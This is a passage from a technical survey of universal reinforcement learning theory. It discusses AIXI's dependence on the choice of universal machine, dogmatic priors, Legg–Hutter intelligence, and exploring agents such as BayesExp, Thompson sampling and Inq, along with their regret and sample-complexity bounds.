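Leike and Hutter themselves call this machine unnatural. It has no program of m bits or fewer. For a lifetime of a million steps, every program has to start with a million bits of key. The machine's design also depends on m, so the result fails if the agent's lifetime is extended while the machine stays the same. They add that long programs also weaken the guarantee for prediction, since a limit of K(x) errors guarantees nothing about the first m steps if K(x) is larger than m.

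The dogmatic prior does not need such an extreme machine. The length of the interpreters that translate between the old machine and the new one shows how far apart they are:

| | Indifference prior | Dogmatic prior |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on AIXI | all policies equally good for m steps | follows π while it expects more than ε |
| Bits needed to run the old machine on the new one | m | about log₂(1/ε), or 7 for ε = 0.01 |
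| Bits needed to run the new machine on the old one | K(m) plus a constant | K(π) + K(ε) plus a constant |

### No invariance theorem

A seven-bit interpreter adds at most 4.9 to the limit on a predictor's total divergence. In the two-lever example, the same seven bits determine whether AIXI can ever earn more than 0.02 per step. AIXI therefore has no counterpart to the invariance theorem for prediction, and any guarantee about its behaviour must assume something about the machine.

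This holds even for simple environments. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any lever with a positive expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can keep AIXI in any loop that yields some reward. Leike and Hutter also consider sequence prediction with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If π guesses every third bit correctly and the others wrongly, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior gets a third of the bits right, while an agent that tosses a coin gets half.

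That example partly answers Hutter's question of whether AIXI predicts sequences as well as Solomonoff's predictor. For some machines and horizons of several steps, it does not. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this failure, which is consistent with the limit of 2^(K(z)+c) errors in Hutter's first paper. Wherever π guesses wrongly, such an agent soon expects almost no reward from following π at that step, so it departs from π, ignoring the later rewards it would lose.

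The difficulty extends to Bayesian agents in general if their class contains environments that react to the agent's actions and the prior can be reweighted freely. Hutter's theorem covers a notable exception, the agent for ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing effective horizon. In an ergodic process no punishment lasts forever, and the horizon eventually grows longer than any temporary punishment.

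Leike points out that the growth of the horizon is essential here. With a discount factor of 0.99, only about 0.004% of the weight lies beyond the next 1,000 steps. The threat of a 1,000-step punishment therefore deters the agent almost as much as the threat of a permanent one, and such a punishment can occur in an ergodic process. The exception does not apply to AIXI, because its class of environments always includes some with permanent punishments.

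A bad machine can completely disable AIXItl, Hutter's computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl considers only programs below a certain length and running time. It admits a program only if it finds a proof, within a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that the program never overstates the value of its own policy. Leike describes a machine that behaves exactly like an ordinary one but also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it found one, it would output a value above the possible maximum.

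If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine always works normally. But by Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the excessive value will never appear. It therefore cannot certify any program, and AIXItl has no policy to choose from.

### Pareto optimality

In a 2002 article, Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in another sense, called Pareto optimality, for the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Suppose the two-arm problem had a third lever that always gives 0. Always pulling that lever would not be Pareto optimal, because always pulling lever A would earn more whatever lever B gives.

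Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose a policy σ were at least as good as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. Then at some history that both policies can reach, π takes an action α and σ takes a different one. Now consider an environment that produces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is α and 0 forever otherwise. π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

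The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to store one finite history and one action. Every other policy does worse than π in some environment of this kind, so none Pareto dominates π. Leike later extended the proof to policies that choose their actions at random. The environments in the proof have only finitely many hidden states, so every policy is Pareto optimal even in classes much smaller than AIXI's. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI even to an agent that always chooses the worst action.

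### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a numerical measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent's score is its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ(ν) w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν. The measure is meant to express an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The sum equals the value of π in the mixture ξ. AIXI maximizes this value, so it has the highest possible score by definition. No agent scores exactly 0 or 1, because some environments always give a reward of 1 and others always give 0, whatever the agent does.

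This ranking holds only if the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter first keep the measure fixed and change the agent. Some computable policy comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, since a program can store the worst policy's responses up to the point where discounting makes later rewards negligible. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow that policy. The resulting agent is still an AIXI with a universal prior, but it scores close to the minimum under the original prior.

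One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the prior used to score it. Suppose the new prior gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal prior brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

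These priors are contrived, and a sensible restriction might exclude them. Leike and Hutter mention a symmetric prior, under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2, but the definition of the measure contains no such restriction. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", since every optimality property proven for it is either trivial or dependent on the machine.

### Optimality by construction

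None of this contradicts the claim that AIXI is optimal under its own prior. Hutter suggested in 2009 that one may regard AIXI as optimal by construction, as statisticians regard Laplace's rule and Gittins' solution to the bandit problem.

Laplace's rule gives the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses as (k+1)/(n+2), so three heads in three tosses give 4/5. This forecast is correct if every bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand. In 1979, John Gittins found a way to compute the best policy for bandits with independent levers and geometric discounting. His method calculates a number for each lever separately, and the agent pulls the lever with the highest number. The two-arm agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which never tries lever B, follows this policy exactly. A different prior would give a different forecast or choice of lever, but that does not make either method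 defective.

On this view, an agent with the dogmatic prior has a bad belief but acts on it soundly. Someone who was 99% certain that disobedience would bring permanent misery would be right to obey. An observer who knows that lever B gives 1 has information that the agent lacks, and no decision rule can make up for that. Hutter concludes that the theorems comparing AIXI with the informed agent would then measure only how much harder it is to act when μ is unknown, and would no longer test whether AIXI is optimal. The loss in HeavenHell would be an unavoidable result of not knowing μ.

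*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which Hutter co-authored, adopts this position. It describes AIXI as optimal in the "precise sense" that it achieves the highest expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments weighted by the universal prior. AIXI is therefore the upper limit of the Legg–Hutter scale.

The argument is sound, but it can be used to defend any other policy equally well. A finite-lifetime agent that always pulls the worst lever is also optimal by construction under the dogmatic prior for that policy. Calling an agent Bayes-optimal therefore rules out no behaviour until someone has justified the prior. Gittins' solution also depends on its prior, but a person who applies it to a particular bandit problem usually knows something about the levers. Hutter had hoped for a "parameterless" model that would need no such knowledge.

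*From AGI to ASI* reports the common view that the choice of machine is irrelevant in the limit because an interpreter adds only a fixed overhead, but concedes that the choice may still matter in practice. The argument from fixed overhead is valid for prediction but fails for AIXI even in the limit, since the overhead in the example with the two levers is only seven bits and the loss continues forever. As a remedy, the paper suggests training an approximate universal predictor or agent on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which amounts to letting data about the actual world shape the prior.

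### Natural Turing machines

If AIXI's behaviour depends so much on its prior, we would like a reason to prefer some universal machines to others. Hutter listed the search for "natural" universal machines among his open problems, ranking it second in importance and first in difficulty. A modest version of the problem would be to list desirable properties and show that at least one machine has them all, while an ambitious version would be to identify the best machine.

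The most developed attempt is Markus Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, which begins with a string s of a million random bits. On an ordinary machine, s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s when its program is the single bit 0; any other program must be a 1 followed by a program for the ordinary machine, which it then runs. It is also universal, but it gives s a probability of at least 1/2. It needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller's idea is that unnatural machines, like the second one here, are hard to imitate.

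He turns this into a random walk. A universal machine that has read one bit may behave like a different universal machine, so random bits lead from one machine to the next. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the fraction of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine, regardless of where the walk started.

Müller proves that no such stable pattern exists for the set of all machines. He constructs an endless chain in which each machine leads to the next with a probability that rapidly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain has a positive chance of never leaving it. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but the result depends on the restriction.

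There is also a deeper reason for the failure. Permuting a machine's output strings, as if renaming the objects they describe, produces another machine that the method cannot distinguish from the first. There are infinitely many such copies, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total exceed 1. Müller argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will retain this ambiguity. It would matter for an agent because a renaming can swap the percepts that carry reward 0 with those that carry reward 1, which would turn a threat of permanent punishment into a promise of permanent reward.

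Another proposal is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines that have short interpreters in both directions. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the reference machine. The proposal may also fail to exclude the dogmatic machine, which by their figures has short interpreters in both directions when π is a simple policy, such as always taking the same action. A limit strict enough to exclude it would have to be only a few bits, and interpreters between two ordinary machines may well be longer than that.

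A successful theory of natural machines would need a criterion for naturalness that does not presuppose a machine, at least up to Müller's renamings. It would also have to prove that AIXI does well under every machine that meets the criterion, for instance in all bandit problems. One possible approach uses the fact that each environment that punishes the first departure from π has a counterpart of nearly equal complexity that rewards it. If a natural machine had to give both environments similar weights, the punishments and rewards might roughly cancel, but nobody has shown that this would be enough. Orseau's theorem would still hold even if the theory succeeded, because it applies to every universal prior.

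### Correcting a prior through experience

Early experience might also make up for a poor prior, as a curriculum prepares a student. The question is for which pairs of machines a short sequence of observations brings the belief based on the first close to the belief based on the second. If such a sequence existed for every pair, the choice of machine would matter little for any agent that received the right observations.

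The dogmatic prior shows that such lessons must include an action that departs from π. As long as the agent follows π, its observations leave the share of ν at 100/101. If a teacher makes the agent pull lever B once, a reward of 1 contradicts ν, which predicted 0. The weight of ν then falls to zero, and the agent is left with the original belief ξ, updated on its history. Without a teacher, the agent pulls lever B only if the value of π falls almost to zero.

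But no fixed curriculum works for every universal prior. Given any computable plan of lessons, let π carry out those lessons and always pull lever A afterwards. Under the dogmatic prior for this π, AIXI follows π during the lessons, so they never contradict ν. When they end, AIXI stays with lever A as before, provided that the expected future reward from A is still above ε.

A positive result would therefore have to restrict the set of machines or adapt the lessons to the agent's prior. It would also have to limit the length of the lessons, perhaps in terms of the interpreter between the two machines, since a curriculum longer than the agent's lifetime is useless. The lessons would also have to be safe, because in an environment like HeavenHell a teacher could not undo a wrong first action.

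## Agents that explore more than AIXI

A sceptical prior can keep AIXI from ever testing a better option. Three agents, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, hold the same kind of belief as AIXI but also explore even when this lowers their expected reward. Each is asymptotically optimal, in a somewhat different sense, in every computable environment. A bad prior can delay their approach to optimal behaviour for a very long time but cannot prevent it.

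These agents are easy to compare on the two-arm problem. As before, lever A always gives 0.6, while lever B has a 1% chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 never tries B.

### BayesExp

BayesExp needs a measure of how much an observation teaches the agent. The usual choice is the divergence between the agent's belief after the observation and its belief before it:

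information gain = Σ(ν) w(ν | h′) ln( w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) )

Here w(ν | h) and w(ν | h′) are the weights of environment ν before and after the observation. In the two-arm problem, one pull of B gains ln 100, or about 4.6, if B pays 1, and about 0.01 if it pays 0. Under the agent's own probabilities, the expected gain is 0.056. This equals the entropy of the agent's belief, which measures its total uncertainty, and no experiment can have a higher expected gain.

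An agent that maximizes expected information gain and ignores reward is called a knowledge-seeking agent. Orseau's earlier agents instead looked for percepts they considered improbable, which makes them vulnerable to noise. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) placed these earlier agents in a maze with a tile that produced random percepts, and they stayed at the tile and stopped exploring. The agent that maximized information gain explored normally, because it learns nothing from pure noise about which environment is the true one.

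Lattimore and Hutter first proposed BayesExp, and Leike later revised it. The agent calculates how much information it could expect to gain over one effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, the agent follows the knowledge-seeking policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The threshold falls toward zero over time. If it is 1/t at step t, the two-arm agent starts its first burst of exploration at step 18, when 1/t drops below 0.056.

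BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, even in random environments. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent can gain only a finite amount of information over its lifetime, so its bursts of exploration become rare. Outside the bursts, the agent could not learn more than the small threshold from any plan, so its forecasts must be nearly right for all plans, including those it does not follow.

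The result also requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. Each burst lasts one effective horizon, so if the horizon grew in proportion to the agent's age, a single burst could take up a fixed share of the agent's life.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore when choosing between treatments of unknown quality. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends it to any countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon and then draws again.

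With V*(t) and V(t) as the best available value and the agent's own, Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap goes to zero:

E[ V*(t) − V(t) ] → 0

They call this asymptotic optimality in mean. It allows bad decisions to recur forever if their probability goes to zero. Weak optimality allows them if the share of time they take up goes to zero. Neither property implies the other. Cohen and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, but that paper leaves the question open.

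The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate for its own behaviour. If an environment ν keeps a weight of at least 0.1, the agent draws ν twice in a row with a probability of at least 0.01. When it does, it follows ν's optimal policy for a full effective horizon, even if that horizon starts between two draws. That policy therefore makes up at least 1% of the agent's own random behaviour. This means that the difference between two environments' predictions for the agent's own behaviour is at least a hundredth of the difference between their predictions for ν's optimal policy. Since the difference for the agent's own behaviour shrinks to zero, the difference for ν's optimal policy does too.

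Write π(ρ) for the optimal policy in the environment ρ that the agent has drawn, and π(μ) for the optimal policy in the true one. At late steps, with high probability,

V(π(μ), μ) ≈ V(π(μ), ρ) ≤ V(π(ρ), ρ) ≈ V(π(ρ), μ)

The two approximations hold because μ and ρ now agree about both policies, and the inequality holds because π(ρ) is the best policy in ρ. The agent's policy is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment.

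The argument works for AIXI's full class because the weight of μ does not shrink to zero, so the agent keeps drawing μ and trying the policy that is optimal for it. The argument also works under the dogmatic prior from the previous section. About one draw in 101 selects an ordinary environment instead of the one that punishes disobedience, so the agent eventually disobeys and learns that no punishment follows.

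This can take a long time. In the two-arm problem, an effective horizon that contains 99% of the discount weight lasts about 460 steps. The agent draws the environment in which B gives reward 1 only once in 100 draws, so it waits about 45,500 steps on average before it first pulls B. If B actually gives reward 0, the first pull rules out that environment, but the agent keeps pulling B for the rest of the 460 steps and loses 276 units of reward in total.

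Thompson sampling can also explore when not exploring would be more sensible. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which lever 1 always gives 1−ε, one of n other levers gives 1, and the rest give 0. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls lever 1 and loses 1 over 1,000 steps. Thompson sampling searches for the lever that gives 1 and loses about 500, even if it draws again after every failure.

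Because the agent commits to each draw for a whole horizon, it is not strongly optimal. In another example from the same paper, action β always gives 1/2, while each rival environment gives a higher reward for taking action α twice after some step k. The agent can never rule out the rivals whose step k is still to come, so it keeps drawing them. After the first α, it would do best to return to β, but it takes α again. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value after the first α is at least 0.045 below the best available, no matter how late this happens.

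### Inq

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, avoids this problem by never committing to a plan. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter define an m-step expedition as the plan that maximizes expected information gain over m steps. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of every length, including those that would have started up to m−1 steps earlier. It takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

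min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · expected information gain }

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. There are at most m starting times for each length m, so the total probability of exploring is at most the sum of 1/(m(m+1)) over all m, which is 1.

In the two-arm problem with η = 1, Inq takes the one-step expedition of pulling B with probability 0.056 at every step, so it takes about 18 steps on average to try B.

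To complete a longer expedition, Inq has to choose it again at every step. For a three-step expedition, the highest probability is 1/36 per step, which guarantees only a 1 in 46,656 chance of completing it. Because this chance is positive, Inq would complete such expeditions again and again, and gain infinite information, if their expected information gain stayed above some fixed amount. This is impossible under a prior with finite entropy, which the paper ensures by using weights that fall slightly faster than 2^(−K(ν)). For every length m, the expected gain from even the most informative plan must therefore go to zero. Inq's forecasts for all m-step plans become accurate, its probability of exploring goes to zero, and the Bayes-optimal action that it nearly always takes is close to the best one.

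Randomness is essential to this result. A deterministic agent has to keep making trials, and its value drops each time it starts one. If a trial lowers the agent's value by a quarter, an agent that starts it with probability 1/t at step t is 1/(4t) below the best value, or 0.00025 at step 1,000. It still starts infinitely many trials, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The agent must also be able to abandon a trial, or its value would drop sharply in the middle of each one. Inq can abandon an expedition at every step, so even halfway through, its probability of continuing is small.

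But exploring with probability 1/t would not be enough in every environment. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, …, the agent takes it on average once in its life, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Cohen and colleagues say that simple random exploration fails in general because of rare opportunities like this. Inq's probability of exploring depends on how much there is to learn at that moment, and does not fall merely because the agent is older.

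Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon is bounded. A horizon is bounded if, at every age, the same fixed number of steps contains all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting satisfies this. With a growing horizon, Inq would need accurate forecasts for ever longer plans, and its forecasts might never become accurate enough. Inq's inventors suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

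The proof gives no useful bound on how long Inq can keep exploring at a high rate. For m-step expeditions, it bounds the expected sum of the (m+1)-th powers of the exploration probabilities by mη times the prior's entropy, divided by w(μ). With ten-step expeditions, η = 1, an entropy of 1 and a weight of 2^(−20), Inq could explore at the maximum rate for about 3 × 10^40 steps without exceeding this bound. The prior weight enters as 1/w(μ) rather than as a logarithm, as it does in Hutter's theorem on self-optimizing policies.

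No program can compute a strongly optimal policy for all computable environments, so Inq is incomputable for that class. But Leike constructs a weakly optimal agent that is limit-computable.

### Regret in recoverable environments

An agent in a trap can still be asymptotically optimal, but its regret includes everything it lost by falling in. A regret guarantee therefore requires an environment in which the agent can recover.

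Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if the cost of past mistakes disappears over time. Let one agent follow the optimal policy from the start, and let another follow any policy π until step t and then switch to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if, even for the worst π,

| E*[V*(t)] − Eπ[V*(t)] | → 0

where E* averages over the histories of the optimal policy and Eπ over those of π. In a bandit the difference is always zero, because the levers do not change. In HeavenHell it stays at 1 after a wrong first action.

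The theorem also requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than time. Geometric discounting meets these conditions, but it makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose a robot needs ten steps without reward to get back from a wrong room. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 9.6% of its value whenever the detour happens, so the house is not recoverable. With weights of e^(−√k)/√k, the horizon grows in proportion to √t. The robot then loses 39% at step 100 but only 0.5% at step 1,000,000, and the house is recoverable. The 1/k² weights used earlier fail the horizon condition because their horizon grows in proportion to time.

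Under these conditions, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret: its regret over m steps, divided by m, goes to zero. The proof combines two facts. Late in its life, the agent does nearly as well as possible from its own position, and by recoverability that position is nearly as good as any other. From some step t₀ on, the discounted average of its future losses, compared with any other policy, is therefore below a small number ε. A lemma converts this statement about discounted rewards into one about plain totals:

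regret over m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(1+ε)/(1−ε)

Here H is the effective horizon at step m, the number of steps after which only a share ε of the discount weight remains. The agent may lose everything before t₀, then loses at most about ε per step, and may lose a little more at the end because the discounted value includes rewards after step m. For t₀ = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on total loss over a million steps is about 20,400, or 2% per step. A smaller ε lowers the long-run average, but it may require a much later t₀.

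Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable computable environment. Inq does too if its discount weights meet the conditions, because strong optimality implies optimality in mean when rewards are bounded. This improves in one respect on Hutter's theorem about self-optimizing policies, because one agent with a prior over all computable environments is enough, whereas Hutter's theorem requires a separate mixture for each class of environments.

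But the theorem does not determine t₀, so it sets no limit on the regret at any particular time. For example, a regret of m/ln(ln m) is sublinear, yet it averages 38% of the maximum reward per step after a million steps and 18% after 10^100 steps. For bandits with K levers, by contrast, the best worst-case regret over m steps is of order √(Km). With ten levers and a million steps, this is about 3,200, or 0.3% of the maximum reward per step, up to a constant factor. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for a class as large as theirs without further assumptions.

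Without recoverability, even the informed agent can have regret that grows in proportion to time. It maximizes discounted reward, so it may accept a quick gain that permanently lowers its later rewards.

### Tests in small mazes

These agents can run on a computer if the class of environments is small. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter published the first comparison of such agents running on a computer in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), using a program called AIXIjs. The agent starts in the top left corner of a maze of 10 × 10 tiles and sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 for each step on an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, so the best policy is to go there and stay.

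In the simplest version, the agent knows the layout but not where the dispenser is. It plans six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures, with a discount factor of 0.99. Aslanides and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

Thompson sampling did clearly worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, although only Thompson sampling has the guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Aslanides reports that in 50 runs it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. Each environment it samples places the dispenser on a particular tile, and the agent goes there and waits, even if it finds nothing. If the tile is more than six steps away, the reward lies beyond the planning horizon and the agent moves aimlessly. The Bayes-optimal agent keeps moving, because every tile without the dispenser makes the remaining ones more likely to hold it. The gap narrowed with ten steps of planning and 100 milliseconds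 of computing time per action, because Thompson sampling simulates only one environment at a time. Thompson sampling did better than Q-learning, a standard method, used with random exploration.

The Bayes-optimal agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. Aslanides and colleagues show that it settled for an inferior dispenser in a 20 × 20 maze and never found the better one.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* added Inq and BayesExp to the comparison in 2019, using the same settings. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well in the 10 × 10 maze. In a 20 × 20 maze, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, which again moved aimlessly when it drew a distant dispenser.

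The mazes used in 2017 and 2019 had no traps. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues gave each tile of a 10 × 10 maze a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. They ran each agent 20 times, with 1,200 simulated futures per action. BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling all explored until they fell into traps.

These experiments cannot confirm the theorems, which concern the limit of infinite time. The experiments also test the planner as much as the method of exploration, because with a discount factor of 0.99, the six steps that the agents look ahead contain only 6% of the discount weight. However, the results show that an agent without the asymptotic guarantee can do better at first, and that the three agents with a guarantee have no protection against traps.

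### Why full exploration can be fatal

Poor planning was only one reason the agents fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues' theorem on destruction, mentioned earlier, relies on the fact that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment has to try everything.

The theorem's main assumption, called No Heaven, is that the value of the agent's future in the true environment eventually stays at least a fixed amount below the maximum. Individual rewards may still reach the maximum infinitely often. The theorem also requires a recurring dangerous situation that a program could recognize. For some computable policy and some number of steps k, following the policy for k steps from that situation must destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability ε > 0.

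Suppose a robot passes a cliff every day, and stepping over the edge destroys it with a probability of at least 1%. Suppose also that the robot is strongly optimal but steps over the edge only four times in its life. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fifth such step and then gives a reward of 1 forever. ν is computable, because its program only has to count to five. The robot never takes the fifth step, so it has the same experiences in ν as in the true environment. In ν it could obtain the maximum value each time it passes the cliff, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below that, so it is not optimal in ν, which contradicts the premise.

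The same argument applies to any number of attempts, so the robot must keep stepping over the edge as long as it keeps passing the cliff. Its chance of surviving is at most 37% for 100 attempts and at most 0.004% for 1,000. With probability 1, it is eventually destroyed unless it reaches a point where it can no longer access the danger. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has reached this point incapacitated, because a real-world agent that can no longer harm itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too.

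The theorem holds for any event, so it does not depend on how destruction is defined. It also implies that a strongly optimal agent brings about every good event that stays within its reach. For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion covers only dangers that are present for a positive fraction of the time. Cohen and colleagues say that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

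AIXI can refuse the fifth step because it weighs the small chance of ν against the likely harm, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent must take it.

Whether this makes asymptotic optimality undesirable depends on the environment. In a recoverable environment, no mistake does lasting damage, so the agent can safely try everything and the guarantee yields sublinear regret. If the agent can be destroyed, the guarantee means little, because even a destroyed agent satisfies it. An agent designed for all computable environments cannot know beforehand which kind it is in.

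The theorem is as vague about time as the guarantees are, so an agent that needs 10^40 steps to finish exploring may never reach the cliff in a realistic lifetime. But the agent would not learn the best policy in that time either, which removes the reason for wanting the guarantee. Harm can also come early, as it did in the maze with traps.

Cohen and colleagues liken safer exploration to raising children. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that mistakes may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which experiments are too dangerous. An agent raised this way would explore fully only while it could recover from its mistakes, and would then have to give up asymptotic optimality.

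| Agent | When it explores | Guarantee in computable environments | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | when it expects to gain reward by exploring | not even weakly optimal | – |
| BayesExp | when the expected information gain exceeds a falling threshold | weakly optimal | finite-entropy prior; horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | when the environment it has drawn calls for it | optimal in mean | positive prior weight for the true environment |
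| Inq | at random, more often if there is more to learn | strongly optimal | finite-entropy prior; bounded horizon |
| Any agent that is optimal in mean | – | sublinear regret, without a rate | recoverable environment; positive, non-increasing discount weights; horizon grows more slowly than time |

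## Bounds for finite time under stronger assumptions

The guarantees for BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq put no limit on how long the agent needs to become nearly optimal. A bound with a rate requires a limit that is fixed in advance and holds for every environment in the class. No agent can have such a bound for the class of all computable environments.

A step counts as an error if the agent's value is more than some small fixed amount below the best value still available. As in Lattimore and Hutter's proof against strong optimality, a lever may start to give reward only after some step T. A deterministic agent that tests the lever forever makes infinitely many errors if the lever never gives reward. If the agent instead stops testing, it makes infinitely many errors when T comes after its last test.

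If T were at most 1,000, a single test at step 1,001 would be conclusive. One way to obtain a rate is therefore to restrict the class to finitely many environments, or to a class that finitely many environments approximate closely. Another is to give the agent a mentor.

### Acting on the best remaining hypothesis

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, give the agent a list of N deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent chooses the environment and policy that together give the highest value, and follows that policy. When a percept contradicts the chosen environment, the agent crosses off every environment inconsistent with what it has seen so far and chooses again from the rest.

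The agent uses no prior weights. In the two-arm problem, it pulls B first because one of its hypotheses is that B gives 1, which is more than the 0.6 from lever A. It does this even if a Bayesian agent would consider that hypothesis very unlikely. If B gives 0, the agent switches to A and has lost 0.6 in total.

Let γ be the discount factor and let value be the discounted sum of rewards, which is at most 1/(1−γ). Sunehag and Hutter prove that the optimistic agent's value is within ε of the best value still available from its own history, except at no more than

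N · ln( 1/(ε(1−γ)) ) / (1−γ)

steps. The proof starts from the number of steps, ℓ, after which all remaining rewards together are worth at most ε. If the current hypothesis survives the next ℓ steps, the agent collects exactly the rewards that the hypothesis predicted. No policy could have promised more in any environment still on the list, and the true environment never leaves the list. The agent is therefore within ε of the best available value.

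An error can thus occur only in the ℓ steps before a percept contradicts the hypothesis. There are at most N−1 contradictions, because each one removes at least one false environment. The number of errors is therefore less than Nℓ, which is at most the expression above.

For a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated loss of 1% of the maximum value, the formula allows about 461 errors per environment, or about 461,000 for a list of 1,000 environments.

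Random environments are harder because no single percept may be enough to rule out a false candidate. For these, Sunehag and Hutter remove a candidate when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction z of the highest probability any candidate assigns. With N candidates, the agent eventually comes within ε of the best value and stays there with probability at least 1 − z(N−1), but the result doesn't bound how long this takes. With 1,000 candidates, a 99% guarantee requires a z of about 0.00001.

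### Testing random environments by their rewards

*The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a rate for any list of N environments, including random ones that depend on the whole history. An agent's sample complexity is a number of errors that it exceeds only with small probability δ, whichever environment on the list is true. An error is again a step at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best value available from its own history.

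Because histories never repeat, the algorithm, called MERL, cannot estimate probabilities by counting. It compares predicted and actual rewards instead:

1. Among the environments still on its list, MERL finds the two that disagree most about the value of some policy over the next d steps. It considers only policies that are optimal in one of these environments.
2. If they disagree by more than ε/4, it follows that policy for d steps and records how far the reward fell short of the higher prediction and how far it exceeded the lower one.
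3. If no two environments disagree that much, MERL takes one step that is optimal for the first environment on the list.
4. It removes an environment whose recorded differences add up to more than chance would explain.

Suppose two environments predict discounted rewards of 8 and 5 for some policy, and the agent receives 5.5. The recorded differences are 2.5 and 0.5. One trial is weak evidence because the rewards are random. For the true environment, the differences average zero, so their sum grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of trials. If an environment's prediction is wrong by a fixed amount in every trial, the sum of its differences grows in proportion to the number of trials and eventually exceeds the limit.

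The true value lies between the two extreme predictions, so at least one of them is wrong by more than ε/8. MERL cannot determine which one, and this makes the proof much harder. When MERL stops testing, all remaining environments give nearly the same value to every relevant policy, so a policy that is optimal for one of them is nearly optimal for the true environment.

Up to a constant and smaller logarithmic terms, the number of errors is at most

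N / (ε²(1−γ)³) · ln²( N/(δε(1−γ)) )

The constant is very large. With only two environments, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum value and a failure probability of 5%, the first factor is 2,000, but the full bound in the proof allows about 1.7 trillion errors. This figure reflects how loose the proof's bound is, not how slowly MERL would learn.

Lattimore and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better for every class. They use N environments with N actions each, and in each environment a different action is slightly better than the rest. An agent has to test every action many times to detect the difference. Any algorithm must therefore make at least on the order of N/(ε²(1−γ)³) · ln(1/δ) errors, which matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors.

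### The price of a longer list

A Bayesian predictor with equal weights on N deterministic sequences makes at most log₂ N mistakes, so doubling N raises this bound by only one. Both bounds for acting agents grow at least in proportion to N.

A list of all environments with programs of at most k bits can have up to 2^k entries. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the maximum value. The last column gives only the factor N/(ε²(1−γ)³).

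| Longest program | Mistakes in prediction | Errors of the optimistic agent | Main factor for random environments |
|---|---|---|---|
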